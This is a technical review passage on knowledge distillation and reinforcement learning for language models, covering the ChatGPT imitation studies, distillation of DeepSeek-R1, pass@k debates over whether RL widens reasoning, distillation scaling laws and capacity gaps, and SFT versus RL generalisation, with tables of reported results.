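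Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitators' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitators also matched ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13 per cent of the time before training and 81 per cent after, against 83 per cent for a second reply from ChatGPT itself. But when the researchers asked how one family of RL algorithms improves on another, the imitator gave a confident, well-organised answer that was completely wrong.

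On benchmarks of general knowledge and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, a failing the raters had missed. More imitation data didn't help. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual queries, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The researchers then had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of that benchmark. Training the same base model on these raised its score from 20 to 27.

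This looks consistent with the coverage argument, since the model gained a lot where the training data resembled the test and lost where it didn't. But part of the difference may come from format. The benchmark requires an exact match, and the 6,000 examples taught the model to answer in a few words, while the conversations taught it to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the losses partly to a conflict between conversational data and the benchmarks. Six thousand short answers also can't have contained many of the tested facts, so the targeted training probably helped the model retrieve what it already knew. That fits the researchers' view that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and fine-tuning teaches the model to extract it. They concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

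### Distilling DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained the R1 students on 800,000 samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares one of them, trained by SFT alone, with a model trained by RL alone. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B. The RL model trained for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. The scores are percentages of correct answers on a single attempt.

| Benchmark | R1, the teacher | Distilled 32B | RL-only 32B |
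|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (school competition maths) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

A student that had copied only R1's manner couldn't have done this. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a student gets no credit for sounding like a good mathematician.

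The comparison was unequal because the student benefited from RL that DeepSeek had already run on a model of 671 billion parameters, while the RL-only model had to discover good reasoning through its own training. This is still the relevant comparison for a developer who can already obtain R1's answers, but it doesn't show that SFT is a better way to discover good reasoning. DeepSeek calls distillation economical and effective, but says that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

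### What 920 answers taught

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, obtained much of this effect with very little data. They took the 920 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023, collected one R1 answer to each, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on the pairs for five passes. They kept the wrong answers, about 15 per cent of the total. They compared the student with three published models that other teams had trained by RL from the same base. Training the student took under three hours on 16 GPUs, whereas the RL runs typically took over 48 hours on more than 64.

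Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether the student had merely picked up R1's verbal habits. Both R1 and the student frequently wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", while the base model and the RL models seldom did. So the researchers blocked the student from producing these words and tested it again.

| Benchmark | Base model | Best RL model | Distilled | Distilled, words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
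| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 50.6 | 61.2 | 50.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition maths) | 1.9 | 20.9 | 34.6 | 26.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| MATH500 | 70.1 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.7 |

(For AIME 2025, the comparison with blocked words starts from 52.9, not 50.0.)

Blocking words such as "wait" and "alternatively" lowered the student's scores most on the hardest tests, but it still scored far above the base model and about as well as the best RL models. The student also found substitutes for the words. On one problem, it switched to Chinese where it would have used one of them, and continued in Chinese to doubt its method and propose others. By GPT-4o's count, the student changed approach about eight times per AIME 2024 answer normally and four times with the words blocked.

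In this case manner and skill partly overlap, because a habit of stopping to check is a manner of writing that also catches errors. The 2023 imitators got no comparable benefit from copying ChatGPT's lists and confident tone.

The student also wrote much longer answers, averaging about 14,000 tokens on AIME 2024 against 7,900 for the strongest RL model on that test and 1,100 for the base model, so some of its advantage comes from using more computation per question. Because the training set was old AIME papers, its AIME scores partly measure how well it solves new problems of a familiar kind. Its gains on GPQA, and its score of 75.1 on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro against 70.9 for the best RL model, are better evidence that the skill transferred.

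### Sharpening and widening

A student could improve this much without learning to solve anything new, if it had merely become more reliable at problems it already solved now and then. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model might solve one problem 20 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, giving an average pass@1 of 10.5 per cent and an average pass@256 of 96 per cent. If training raises the first success rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and average pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. The model is then more useful, even though it can no longer solve the second problem.

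Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained with RL for mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and for five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution used valid reasoning.

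By contrast, the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every value of $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL stays within what the base model can already do, while distillation brings in new patterns of reasoning from the teacher. If so, a student that learns only what its examples cover is less limited than it sounds, because those examples supply reasoning it couldn't have found alone. But the finding about distillation rests on one 7-billion-parameter student.

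Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found, however, that distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve only when it brought in new knowledge. When the teacher's answers conveyed only patterns of reasoning, the student got better at easier questions and worse at the hardest, much as it would have under reinforcement learning. R1's 800,000 samples could well have carried new knowledge, but Hu and colleagues' 920 are less likely to have done so. Hu and colleagues also measured at most eight attempts per problem, too few to settle whether their student's range had widened.

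### Replies on what RL can add

The claim that RL only sharpens has drawn several replies, and some of the best material for them is in the original paper. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it as training went on:

| Measure | Base model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, training problems | 9.9 | 26.1 | 33.6 | 42.5 |
| Pass@1, test problems | 10.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
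| Pass@256, test problems | 69.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss of range came afterwards. The loss looks more like an effect of training too long than a fixed property of RL.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that continuing RL on problems a model can already solve concentrates probability on a few favoured solutions without extending the model's range. RL usually samples about eight answers to each problem. If only one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already indistinguishable from 1. In their main experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes over the data raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent but lowered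 pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Ordinary RL made some of these solvable, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts were wrong, pass@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO would get no training signal from such problems, so the researchers gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which made the failed attempts less likely. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, it rose by at most 0.4 points.

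Even a real rise in pass@256 needn't mean that RL created an ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in a hundred, it will probably solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, and a researcher will record a new ability even though the model could already solve the problem a tenth as often.

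*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the dispute over whether RL teaches new skills partly a matter of wording. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in the steps multiply. With 30 independent steps, a model that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time finishes correctly about once in 800 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it finishes correctly about once in five. RL can therefore bring problems within practical reach just by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

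Other work from 2026 lends more support to Yue and colleagues. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss of range to borderline problems, where RL can settle on a wrong approach before it samples one of the rare correct ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that, on arithmetic, RL changed the distribution of the model's outputs but left its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that RL sharpens performance where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

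A teacher is most useful on problems just beyond what the student can already solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find where each of five models began to fail. They picked 20 problems around that point, ran a little SFT on a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The two methods differed in the choice of RL problems as well as the teacher's help, so the teacher's solutions may not explain the whole gain. Still, a few dozen examples can't directly cover many problems, and the models improved on competition problems that weren't among them.

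### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The failed imitation of ChatGPT and the successful distillation of R1 differ in several ways. Dataset size is one, but it can't be the main explanation for the different results. Lambert puts Stanford Alpaca, a typical set from 2023, at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, at about 10 billion. But Hu and colleagues used at most 15 million tokens (920 answers, each cut off at 16,384), a tenth of what Gudibande and colleagues had tried.

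The written reasoning probably made the largest difference. ChatGPT's replies mostly presented finished answers, so a student could imitate the wording without seeing how to reach the answers. R1's answers include the false starts and corrections, so the student learns from those too. The best evidence is the Shanghai team's controlled experiment, in which removing the reasoning eliminated nearly all of the gain on AIME. Yu and colleagues cite several other studies in which models did badly or generalised poorly after SFT without written reasoning, and one in which accuracy fell again when the reasoning became too long.

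Checking answers also helped. Programs can check mathematics and code, but not most chat replies. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek, when developing R1, used rejection sampling after the first stage of RL and mixed the selected answers with other data for the next round of SFT. Hu and colleagues got good results without removing wrong answers, so checking is useful but evidently not essential.

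The students had also improved. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B could solve 70 per cent of the MATH500 problems and 17 per cent of AIME 2024. This supports the advice from 2023 to invest in base models. It also supports the view that fine-tuning draws out what pretraining put in, since 920 answers could hardly have taught competition mathematics from nothing. (How much of this depends on the student's size is a separate question.)

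Finally, Natural Questions tests facts, which a student either knows or doesn't, whereas on AIME a student can work out the answers and check them. The success with R1 therefore doesn't overturn the earlier finding about facts, where the coverage argument remains strong.

### Students that beat their teachers

Gudibande and colleagues described imitation models as "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they copy. DeepSeek's results fit that description, since none of its six students matched R1's single-attempt score on any benchmark in the comparison.

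However, imitation doesn't always limit a student to its teacher's level. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem in 80 per cent of its attempts. If a developer discards the failures, the student trains only on correct solutions, and it would beat the teacher on that problem if it learned to reproduce them perfectly.

R1's development is a modest example. The checkpoint that supplied the candidate answers solved 30.4 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, and the next checkpoint, after SFT on the selected answers and the added data, solved 33.2 per cent. On medium problems the two were nearly level, at 81.8 and 81.4 per cent. The difference on hard problems is small enough to be noise, and both checkpoints are versions of one very large model, so this is closer to self-improvement than to teaching a smaller student. It does show that SFT on selected answers needn't lose much of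 what a model learned through RL.

A student can also beat its teacher's single-attempt score by using more computation. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0 per cent on AIME 2024 with a single attempt at each question, and 86.7 per cent when it answered each question 64 times and the most common answer counted. Its teacher, R1, scored 79.8 per cent with a single attempt, but the same voting method raises R1's score to 86.7 per cent as well.

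Continuing training with RL is more promising, because the reward doesn't depend on what the teacher could do. DeepSeek left RL out of its students' training to isolate the effect of distillation, and said that adding it could raise their scores substantially. Despite their doubts about RL, Yue and colleagues also suggest starting it from a distilled model, which would have a better range of solutions to sample from.

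The largest margin over a teacher so far came from on-policy distillation. In the bug-fixing experiment, the student made far fewer unnecessary changes than the SFT model that taught it. The teacher was unusually easy to beat on that measure because SFT had made it prone to rewriting code that was already correct.

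## Whether the student's size sets the limit

DeepSeek's largest R1 student has about a tenth of R1's parameters, so its size alone may explain why it fell short of its teacher. If size sets the limit, a different loss function, better data or training on the student's own attempts can bring the student closer to that limit but can't raise it.

### How to tell a capacity limit from a generalisation limit

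A student that is too small for its task falls short even on new examples of the kind it trained on, while one that generalises badly does well on those examples but fails on other kinds. In the coverage formula, $S = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$, too little capacity lowers $a$, the score on covered cases, while poor generalisation lowers only $b$, the score on uncovered cases.

The Sokoban models are a clear case of poor generalisation, because varied training prompts fixed Qwen2.5-7B's failure on renamed moves without making the model larger.

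A low score on the training distribution doesn't prove a capacity limit. The student may have had too little training or too few examples, so a researcher has to add more of both and see whether the gap closes. A capacity limit is easier to rule out. If a student scored higher before distillation than after it, its size can't explain the lower score, because the same network has already reached a higher one.

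The test can miss some effects of size. A network might learn a shortcut because it is too small to represent the general method. It would then do well on the training distribution and fail elsewhere.

### A scaling law for distillation

The best evidence that size matters comes from pretraining. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. Each student started from scratch and matched the teacher's full probabilities for every next token. The researchers then measured its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the true next token, on text it hadn't seen. They fitted this law:

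$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses, $N_S$ is the student's number of parameters, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary pretraining on that many tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The law predicts losses to within about 1 per cent.

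The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains longer, so a very large, well-trained student matches its teacher. The teacher's size and training data affect the result only through its loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one trained briefly if their losses are equal.

A better teacher lowers the first term, $L_T$, but raises the factor in the middle, because its predictions are harder for the student to match. At first the student improves as the teacher does, but once the teacher is too far ahead, improving the teacher further makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

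Busbridge and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen in a much simpler setting, where the teacher and student build a target function out of fixed components. Suppose that the target is a sum of four components, each with coefficient 1, and the student can represent only two of them. The teacher can represent more, but the root of its summed squared coefficients can't exceed 1.41. These are the errors that follow:

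| Components available to the teacher | Coefficient on each | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.47 |

With four components the teacher is far more accurate, but it must shrink every coefficient to stay within its budget. The student copies the shrunken values for its two components and gains nothing from the other two. The trade-off may be less strict for real teachers. But in a test with small neural networks, a student also got worse when a teacher of fixed size had trained on too much data, so the teacher's size alone wasn't responsible.

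The law also predicts that, with unlimited data, a student with the best possible teacher for its size reaches the same loss as a model of that size with unlimited ordinary pretraining. With any other teacher, it does worse. So the student's size sets a floor on its loss, and the floor shows up on the training distribution, as a capacity limit should. But this floor applies to every way of training the network, and distillation doesn't raise it if the developer chooses the teacher well.

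It is unclear how much of this carries over to SFT on written answers. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold there but say they can't be sure. Their models also scored close to chance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so the experiments provide little evidence about reasoning.

A student's capacity doesn't depend only on its parameter count either. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, pretrained a student of 400 million parameters with teachers of 0.8 to 3.9 billion. Its loss was 0.896 bits per byte without a teacher, 0.871 with medium-sized teachers and 0.873 with the largest. They then changed the student so that its final internal state for each token fed into its processing of the next, which added only 3 per cent to its parameters. The loss now fell from 0.860 with the smallest teacher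 to 0.851 with the largest, without rising again at any point. The original student's rise from 0.871 to 0.873 was tiny, and the modified student needed more computation in training. But the drop from 0.871 to 0.851 is larger, and the two students are almost the same size.

### The minimum-width argument

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, attribute the floor to the student's width, the number of values in the vector that represents each token inside the network. A network represents a feature, such as "this text is French", as a direction in the space of these vectors. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but networks can represent many more features by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This is called superposition, and it works because few features are active at once, so they seldom interfere.

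If each feature is inactive for a share $\alpha$ of the time, Sarkar and Deka take the number of features that fit in each dimension from the theory of compressed sensing:

$$g(\alpha)=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At $\alpha = 0.992$ this is about 26. A student of width $d_S$ then has room for $F_S = d_S\,g(\alpha)$ of the teacher's $F$ features. If it keeps the most important ones, its loss can't fall below the total importance of those it drops:

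$$L^* = \sum_{i=F_S+1}^{F} I_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_i^2]$ is its average squared activation. Sarkar and Deka assume that features are rarely active, that the student keeps the most important ones, and that its hidden layer is the main bottleneck. They acknowledge that they haven't proved their argument for networks with many layers.

Sarkar and Deka tested the formula on tiny networks with known features, in 48 configurations. The predicted and actual floors had a correlation of 0.93, but the predictions were off by 93.9 per cent on average. They say that the formula overestimates the floors and describe it as an upper bound, although their theorem states a lower bound. If the formula does overestimate the floors, some students did better than the theorem allows.

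They then studied Pythia-410M, a language model of width 1,024. They counted about 28,700 features in a middle layer using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal states into separate features. By the formula, these features need a width of 1,065, which is more than the model has, so the capacity estimate can't be exact. The count also depends on the autoencoder, which had room for 32,768 features. A larger one might have found more.

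Finally, they distilled Pythia-410M into five students with the same number of layers. The loss is the KL divergence from the teacher in nats per token, which would be zero for a perfect copy.

| Student's width | Parameters | Loss after training | Part attributed to width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 1.320 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 45 million | 1.008 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 127 million | 0.733 | 0.100 |
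| 768 | 247 million | 0.652 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 0.586 | 0.001 |

The widest student has the teacher's width and depth, so it could in principle have copied the teacher exactly, but it stopped at 0.586. Sarkar and Deka call this remainder an architectural baseline that no increase in width can reduce. Insufficient training is a likelier cause. The student trained on about 490 million tokens, little more than one per parameter, whereas the usual rule of thumb for pretraining is about 20 per parameter. A second curve they fitted to the same five results also implies a baseline of only 0.13.

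The losses rise as the students get narrower, and capacity probably explains part of that. But the narrower students also had fewer parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from that of parameter count. The loss also doesn't show which abilities a student lacks. Simple classifiers could identify French, legal and medical text from the narrowest student's internal states almost as accurately as from the teacher's.

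### Small students and long reasoning

The standard reference on the capacity gap in reasoning models is *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, by Li, Yue and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned ten models on solutions to problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems. One experiment compared training on long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short reasoning from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Another compared training on answers from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with training on answers from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for some of the Qwen2.5 students.

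| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smaller students did better with short reasoning and the larger ones with long reasoning, and the Llama models followed the same pattern. The evidence on teacher size is weaker because one of the tests has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

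This looks like a capacity limit, because the 3B student did worse with long reasoning than with short on MATH itself (56.2 against 61.0). But the gap was much smaller for a 1.5B model already specialised in mathematics than for a general model of the same size, so a student's prior training matters as well as its size.

The dataset was also small, at 7,500 problems. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000 solutions, accuracy fell in every model family. Gemma-3-1B dropped to about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B went from 50 to 45 per cent. With more data, the 14B model recovered quickly and reached 66 per cent at 32,000 examples, while the 1.5B model was only just above its original accuracy. The smallest models did not recover even with all 220,000 examples.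 Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 14 to 11 per cent and Gemma-3-1B from 24 to 15.

Luo and colleagues think that the models learn the style of long reasoning before they learn the reasoning itself, and that errors then have more chances to accumulate in the longer answers. After 8,000 examples, about 75 per cent of the Qwen models' answers contained some form of reflection, up from under 5 per cent. To separate the effect of length from that of mathematical knowledge, the researchers set problems that needed only 5 to 15 steps of basic arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 30 per cent while its answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens.

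Some of the valley may come from the training settings. The runs with 8,000 examples used batches of 8, and the runs with 128,000 or more used batches of 128, all at the same peak learning rate. Smaller batches make each update noisier, so the runs differed in update noise as well as in the amount of data.

Another result in the same paper weakens what looks like the strongest evidence for a size limit, the 0.5B model's failure to recover. RL after SFT on 128,000 long solutions took that model 13 per cent above a baseline without that SFT, so a network of its size could evidently do better than SFT had left it. RL after SFT on only 8,000 examples didn't make up the loss. The Shanghai team's 1.7-billion-parameter student likewise got worse with long solutions but improved on some tests with short ones.

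A student may also do poorly because its teacher's answers are hard for it to learn from. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy as starting with a weaker but better-matched teacher and bringing in stronger ones as the student improves. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the teacher instead, using RL to reward a 3-billion-parameter model for answers that were correct, concise and reasonably probable under its 0.5-billion-parameter student. The student's average on four reasoning tests was 33.1 before distillation, 39.2 with the original teacher and 45.5 with the adapted one. The teacher's own score rose only from 67.9 to 69.4. The student's size stayed the same, so at least 6 points of the original shortfall came from a mismatch between the two models.

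### Comparing students with their former selves

Li and colleagues compared distilled students only with each other. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and included each student's score before distillation. In most cases, distillation had lowered the score. The comparisons between teachers had therefore mostly measured which teacher harmed the student less. The student's capacity can't explain the drop, because the same network had already scored higher.

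Li and colleagues proposed mixing long and short reasoning as a remedy, which raised their 3B student's average to 45.9. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the mixed runs used batches ten times as large, and so made a tenth as many updates. They tested the version that mixes answers from large and small teachers. Once the batch sizes matched, a 7B student trained only on the large teacher's answers did as well as one trained on the mix, or better.

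They also objected that the original study kept only training problems that both teachers had solved, which takes away one of the main benefits of a better teacher. For a more realistic test, they picked 15 tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, all from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. They trained each student on all the answers its teacher got right. The table averages their published scores over the 15 tasks. The scores before distillation come from the full tasks and the others from held-out questions.

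| Student | Before distillation | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Kajitsuka and colleagues found that distillation helped students of every size, and that long reasoning worked slightly better than short even for the smallest. A capacity gap appeared between the 14B and 72B teachers only for the 0.5B student, which scored 4.5 points higher with the 14B teacher. Looking at tasks individually, they found signs of a gap between large and small teachers in eight of the eleven tasks where distillation worked, and between long and short reasoning in two of ten. Most of these results come from single runs. The researchers repeated four tasks with new random seeds and found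 no reliable gap, but none of the four was among the eight that had shown signs of a gap between teachers.

They advise checking that distillation beats the student's original score and then, if the teachers differ greatly, choosing the better one. On a task of completing a sequence of brackets, for example, the 72B teacher solved 90 of the training problems and the 14B teacher solved 49. Over three runs, the 1.5B student averaged 49.7 per cent with the better teacher and 13.0 per cent with the weaker one. When both teachers supplied answers to the same 44 problems, the student scored 12 per cent with either. The better teacher helped more here mainly because it provided more correct answers.

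The test questions came from the same tasks as the training data, so these results can also be used to test for a capacity limit. The table shows the results, in per cent, for three tasks with the 14B teacher.

| Task | 0.5B before | 0.5B after | 7B after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following five objects as people swap them | 15.6 | 99 | 98 | 90.0 |
| Working out the order of seven objects from clues | 22.0 | 19 | 58 | 77.2 |
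| Putting words in alphabetical order | 4.4 | 18 | 42 | 50.8 |

On the swapping task, the smallest student matched the 7B student and beat its teacher, so its size did not limit it. On the other two tasks, the gap appeared on the training distribution and narrowed as the students got larger, as it would under a capacity limit. But the students had only 116 and 76 training examples for these tasks, so they may have needed more. Training on 127 examples from QwQ, a better teacher at alphabetical order, provides a partial check for that task. It raised the 7B student's score from 42 to 74 per cent, but the 0.5B student scored 17 per cent, no better than before. Alphabetical order is therefore the most plausible case of a capacity limit among the three tasks.

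## Whether better training data can make up for weak generalisation

A developer who can't use a larger student can still change the training data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, makes the strongest claim for this approach. It argues that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data, often from a poorly matched source, and that SFT with the right data generalises as well as RL.

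### One correct answer to each question

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems. They tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve of general reasoning, in areas such as science, planning and common sense. For RL, they used GRPO with eight rollouts per question. For SFT, they trained the model on one correct answer per question, either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B. Some runs mixed answers from both sources.

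The table's scores are percentages. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten answer options. The last column shows the general reasoning average excluding MMLU-Pro and its variant, MMLU-Pro+.

| Training | Maths average | General reasoning average | MMLU-Pro | GPQA (graduate science) | General average without the MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.7 | 33.8 | 9.2 | 22.7 | 37.5 |
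| RL | 50.9 | 43.8 | 45.7 | 30.3 | 44.7 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 50.3 | 34.9 | 1.1 | 27.3 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 51.3 | 38.7 | 19.4 | 21.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 51.9 | 40.1 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 44.5 |

All four trained models did about equally well at mathematics, the training subject. On general reasoning, however, RL gained 10 points and SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers gained 1, a difference that a mathematics test alone would have missed. SFT on the RL-trained model's answers worked better than SFT on Qwen3-14B's, and a mixture of 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best. Mixtures with half or more of the answers from Qwen3-14B did worse than the RL-trained model's answers alone.

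Much of the gap comes from MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-14B's student scored 1.1 per cent, although guessing would score about 10 per cent. Lack of knowledge can't explain a score so far below chance, and the same student beat the one that had learned from the RL-trained model on GPQA's hard science questions. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in the required format, as seems to have happened with HaluEval in Huan and colleagues' experiments. Without the two MMLU-Pro tests, RL's lead over Qwen3-14B's student shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the 70/30 mixture shrinks from 3.7 to 0.2.

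The same problem may inflate RL's own gain, as RL may partly have taught the model to put its answer where the scoring program checks for it. The base model scored 9.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 10.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, and those two tests and one planning test account for about four-fifths of RL's improvement. Scores on several other tests barely changed.

### As much data as RL uses

RL trains on eight rollouts per question, which is far more text than SFT gets from one answer. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT dataset in steps. The first version had one answer to each question that the model had solved during RL, or about 10,000 examples. The second had as many correct answers to each question as RL had produced, or about 39,000. The third added wrong answers until the total matched RL's, at about 138,000, of which 71 per cent were wrong.

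Even the set of 10,000 led to better general reasoning than the original, larger set, perhaps because the smaller set left out questions the model couldn't yet solve. With 39,000 correct answers, SFT came close to RL. The table shows the general reasoning averages with all 138,000 for Qwen2.5-7B and a second base model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 43.8 | 42.5 |
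| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 43.7 | 42.1 |
| SFT, 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 36.7 | 39.7 |

The 90/10 mixture beat RL by 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the lead is about one standard error of the difference, and each score comes from a single training run. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the same mixture fell behind RL, and the best mixture, 50/50, led RL by 0.1 points. The results support the claim that SFT can match RL on these tests, but not that SFT can beat RL.

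The last row of the table is the most relevant to ordinary distillation. Nearly nine times as much data from Qwen3-14B raised the Qwen2.5-7B student's average only from 34.9 to 36.7. More data helped much less when it came from a separate, stronger model.

The data that let SFT match RL came from a model that had already been trained with RL from the same base model as the student. A developer who has that model has little reason to train a copy of it. The experiment is more useful as evidence about what causes weak generalisation. SFT passed on most of what RL had taught, as it did in the digit experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, so the SFT loss doesn't by itself prevent generalisation.

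An RL run is easier to justify if it can serve many students. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) trains students on rollouts saved from a teacher's RL run. For each question, choosing the rollout the teacher gave the highest probability worked better on average than choosing one at random. Choosing by the student's probabilities worked even better for Gemma-2-2B, the student whose probabilities overlapped least with the teacher's, but this requires every new student to score all the saved rollouts.

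### Rare methods of solution

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra rollouts to the range of methods they contain. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in every rollout and merged the labels into 138 categories, such as modular arithmetic, proof by contradiction and the pigeonhole principle. A few methods appeared very often and many were rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. One answer per question from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and eight answers per question covered 132. The rollouts from the RL run itself covered 137.

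The fixed threshold weakens this evidence, because eight times as many answers from the same model will push more methods past 100 appearances even if each method's share of the data stays the same.

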